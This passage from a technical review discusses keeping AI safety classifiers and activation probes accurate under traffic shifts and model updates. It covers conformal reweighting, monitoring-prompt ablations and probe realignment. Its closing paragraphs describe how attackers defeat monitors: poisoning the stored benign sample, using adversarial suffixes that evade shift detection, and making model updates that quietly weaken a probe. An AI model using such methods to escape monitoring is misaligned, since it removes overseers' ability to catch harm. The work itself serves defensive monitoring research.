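Some methods reset the threshold while the monitor runs. These are often based on conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of possible labels ("harmless", "harmful" or both). It uses calibration data to find a cut-off at which the set contains the true label for a chosen share of items, such as 90%. This guarantee requires new items to come from the same distribution as the calibration items. When traffic changes, a weighted version is designed to compensate by giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new traffic.

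*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reweighting on four classifiers. The target was for the prediction set to contain the true label 90% of the time. The table shows how often it did after the traffic changed, first without reweighting and then with it.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Adversarial suffixes |
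|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83% → 99% | 40% → 79% | 59% → 61% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 37% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 18% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 77% | 19% → 20% | 47% → 53% |

Reweighting clearly helped DeBERTa on two kinds of traffic and did little for the other three classifiers. The weights come from a small model that learns to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. With only 300 calibration prompts and embeddings of 768 to 4,096 dimensions, the small model could separate old from new perfectly. It then rated every calibration prompt as equally unlike the new traffic, so they all got the same minimum weight. This is equivalent to not reweighting, and it produced no error message.

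Leong tried reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions only on known jailbreaks, where it fixed much of the problem. Llama Guard rose from 56% to 89% and ShieldGemma from 69% to 90%. Both failed again with 128 dimensions.

These gains are weak evidence of how well the classifiers distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful, so each percentage is the share of harmful prompts that a classifier either flagged or left undecided. Reweighting raised that share by accepting weaker evidence of harm, as lowering a threshold would. Its effect on false alarms after the change is unknown because the new prompts included no harmless ones.

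The detector that triggers the adjustment also has a threshold. Leong's detector compares recent scores with a stored reference. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from several sources instead of one. Recalibrating the detector on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Automatic adjustment can also hide a loss of discrimination. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a self-adjusting threshold for a question-answering system kept the miss rate near its 10% target through a shift that roughly quadrupled misses at a fixed threshold. But its answer sets contained nearly nine of the ten options, a problem the miss rate alone would have given little sign of. A safety monitor could similarly keep its hit rate steady while false alarms grow, so developers who automate the threshold should also track the threshold itself and the false-alarm rate.

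Such methods usually need the true label soon after each decision, and human labels are expensive. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) addresses that problem. In its test on safety prompts, the underlying classifier chose the right one of 14 categories for 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of adversarial rewrites. A threshold rule can respond to such a drop by leaving more cases undecided, but it can't make the classifier rank the right category first.

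Recalibration can restore precision by leaving more requests unanswered, in the extreme case all of them. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies a system that answers a request only when it is confident enough. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of its answers fell to 75%. Reweighting restored precision to 94%, but the system answered only 46% of requests. A change in the correct outcomes for the same kinds of request was harder to repair. After a mild change, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91% by roughly halving the share of requests answered. After a change twice as severe, the recalibrated system answered none.

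### Changing the prompt, the input or the scoring rule

Developers can often change what a monitor reads or how it scores without training it. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) tests which parts of a prompt matter by dividing a prompt of about 281 lines into 15 parts and removing parts in turn. Three models scored 1,094 transcripts of coding agents for severity from 1 to 10, covering five kinds of failure, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions.

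The study reports two measures that correspond roughly to a shifted threshold and a loss of discrimination. The average error, or distance from the reference scores, shows whether the scores are at the right level, and the rank correlation with the reference scores shows whether they are in the right order. With the full prompt, the average error was 0.98 points and the rank correlation was 0.83.

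| Part removed | Change in average error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Scoring rubric | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour | −0.028 | +0.005 |

The researchers estimate that noise could explain changes of up to about 0.04 in the error and 0.05 in the correlation. Removing the rubric or the example therefore changed the level of the scores without detectably changing their order, and a new mapping from scores to decisions could probably undo most of the damage. Removing the written reasoning also worsened their order, and a new mapping could not repair that. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning made up for most, but not all, of the missing structure.

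Condensing the prompt to 45% of its original length raised the average error by 0.044, while deleting parts of it to reach a similar length raised the error by 0.16 to 0.19.

The reference scores came from a pipeline of AI models that used the same rubric, so removing the rubric was bound to move scores further from them. Rank correlation also covers the whole scale, while a monitor allowed to flag only one benign item in 1,000 depends on how the highest scores are ordered. Still, the results are a good reason to recheck the threshold after any prompt edit, even one that leaves the ranking intact.

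Changing a monitor's input can give it evidence that no threshold could supply. Labels on the review excerpts did this in the restaurant experiment, and a ledger of relevant facts may do it for long transcripts. Changing the rule for combining scores can also take far fewer resources than retraining, as it did for the Gemini probes on long prompts.

Sometimes the software around the monitor is at fault. Leong found that three reasoning models produced no valid scores on 100 prompts with an output limit of 16 tokens, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. The software then recorded a default score. For OpenAI's o3, half of the benign prompts got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but the limit had to be 117 for half of the harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes to get one. At limits in between, the monitor would seem to have lost sensitivity, and the remedy would be to raise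 the limit.

### Realigning or retraining a probe

Some updates to the monitored model make a probe discriminate less well. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models for four tasks, such as detecting harmful requests and personal data. Compressing the models' weights lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights caused a drop that large in 43% of tests, and fine-tuning a compressed model did in 54%.

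Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the models. Duan also found a way to repair probes without labels. Developers run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and keep using the original probe. This realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the criterion was lenient for a safety monitor. A case counted as repaired if the probe regained half of the lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70.

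Realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false-alarm rate after realignment missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind of map and in 13 of 27 with another. Their probes had lost almost no AUC to begin with, and refitting them on the new models changed AUC by a median of only 0.002. Retraining would therefore have helped very little, whereas resetting the threshold on benign prompts fixed the false alarms.

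### From measured curves to a remedy

A developer whose monitor makes more errors in a new context could proceed in this order:

1. Confirm that every item gets a valid score, and count refusals and empty answers separately for harmful and benign items.
2. Score the same harmful and benign items in the old and new contexts, draw both ROC curves, and compare the hit rates at the false-alarm rate in use.
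3. If the hit rates agree closely enough, reset the threshold on benign items from the new context.
4. If the curve holds up within each context but a single threshold performs badly across them, set one threshold per context.
5. If the new curve is lower, try changes to the input, the prompt or the combination rule, and draw the curve again.
6. If it is still lower, realign or retrain the monitor with examples from the new context, test it on items kept out of training, and set a new threshold.

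Retraining is the last option to try because it costs the most and may not work. For example, fine-tuning Martin and Roger's monitor on one kind of long transcript did not reliably improve its performance on another. If no version of the monitor catches enough harm at a tolerable false-alarm rate, the context needs another safeguard, such as human approval of risky actions.

The comparison in step 2 can mislead when the ROC curves cross. Suppose benign and harmful scores have equal spreads in the old context, with a d′ of 2.5, while in the new one the harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.91, but the curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. At 10% false alarms, the hit rate falls from 89% to 80%, but at 0.1% it rises from 28% to 48%. A developer who can tolerate only 0.1% false alarms should therefore keep the monitor and reset its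 threshold. If the monitor is instead the first stage of a two-stage system and flags 10% of benign items, it might need retraining.

A developer with too few harmful examples can't tell the curves apart. If a monitor catches 15 of 20 harmful items, its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The developer can still reset the false-alarm rate, but should treat the hit rate as unknown until more harmful examples are available.

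An adaptive attacker can defeat both the reset and the tests. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the sample of 1,000 benign ones, they used up the whole 1% allowance for false alarms, and the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts at the new threshold. The stored sample therefore needs the same protection as the monitor.

Attackers can also make harmful work score like harmless work. Leong used suffixes optimised against DeBERTa, and the detector that looks for changes in DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard's caught 37 of 49 successful attacks. But when the attack targeted two closely related classifiers at once, it evaded both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had flagged before the attack.

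An attacker who controls a model update can weaken a probe's detection of a single kind of harm. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower a probe's scores for one category of harm at a time. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut the probe's hit rate by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUC check or the benign-score check. Testing the probe on a stored set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed all three, though Shire and Kim designed that test after seeing the attacks. Such a set protects only the categories it covers, and only while the attacker doesn't know what is in it.
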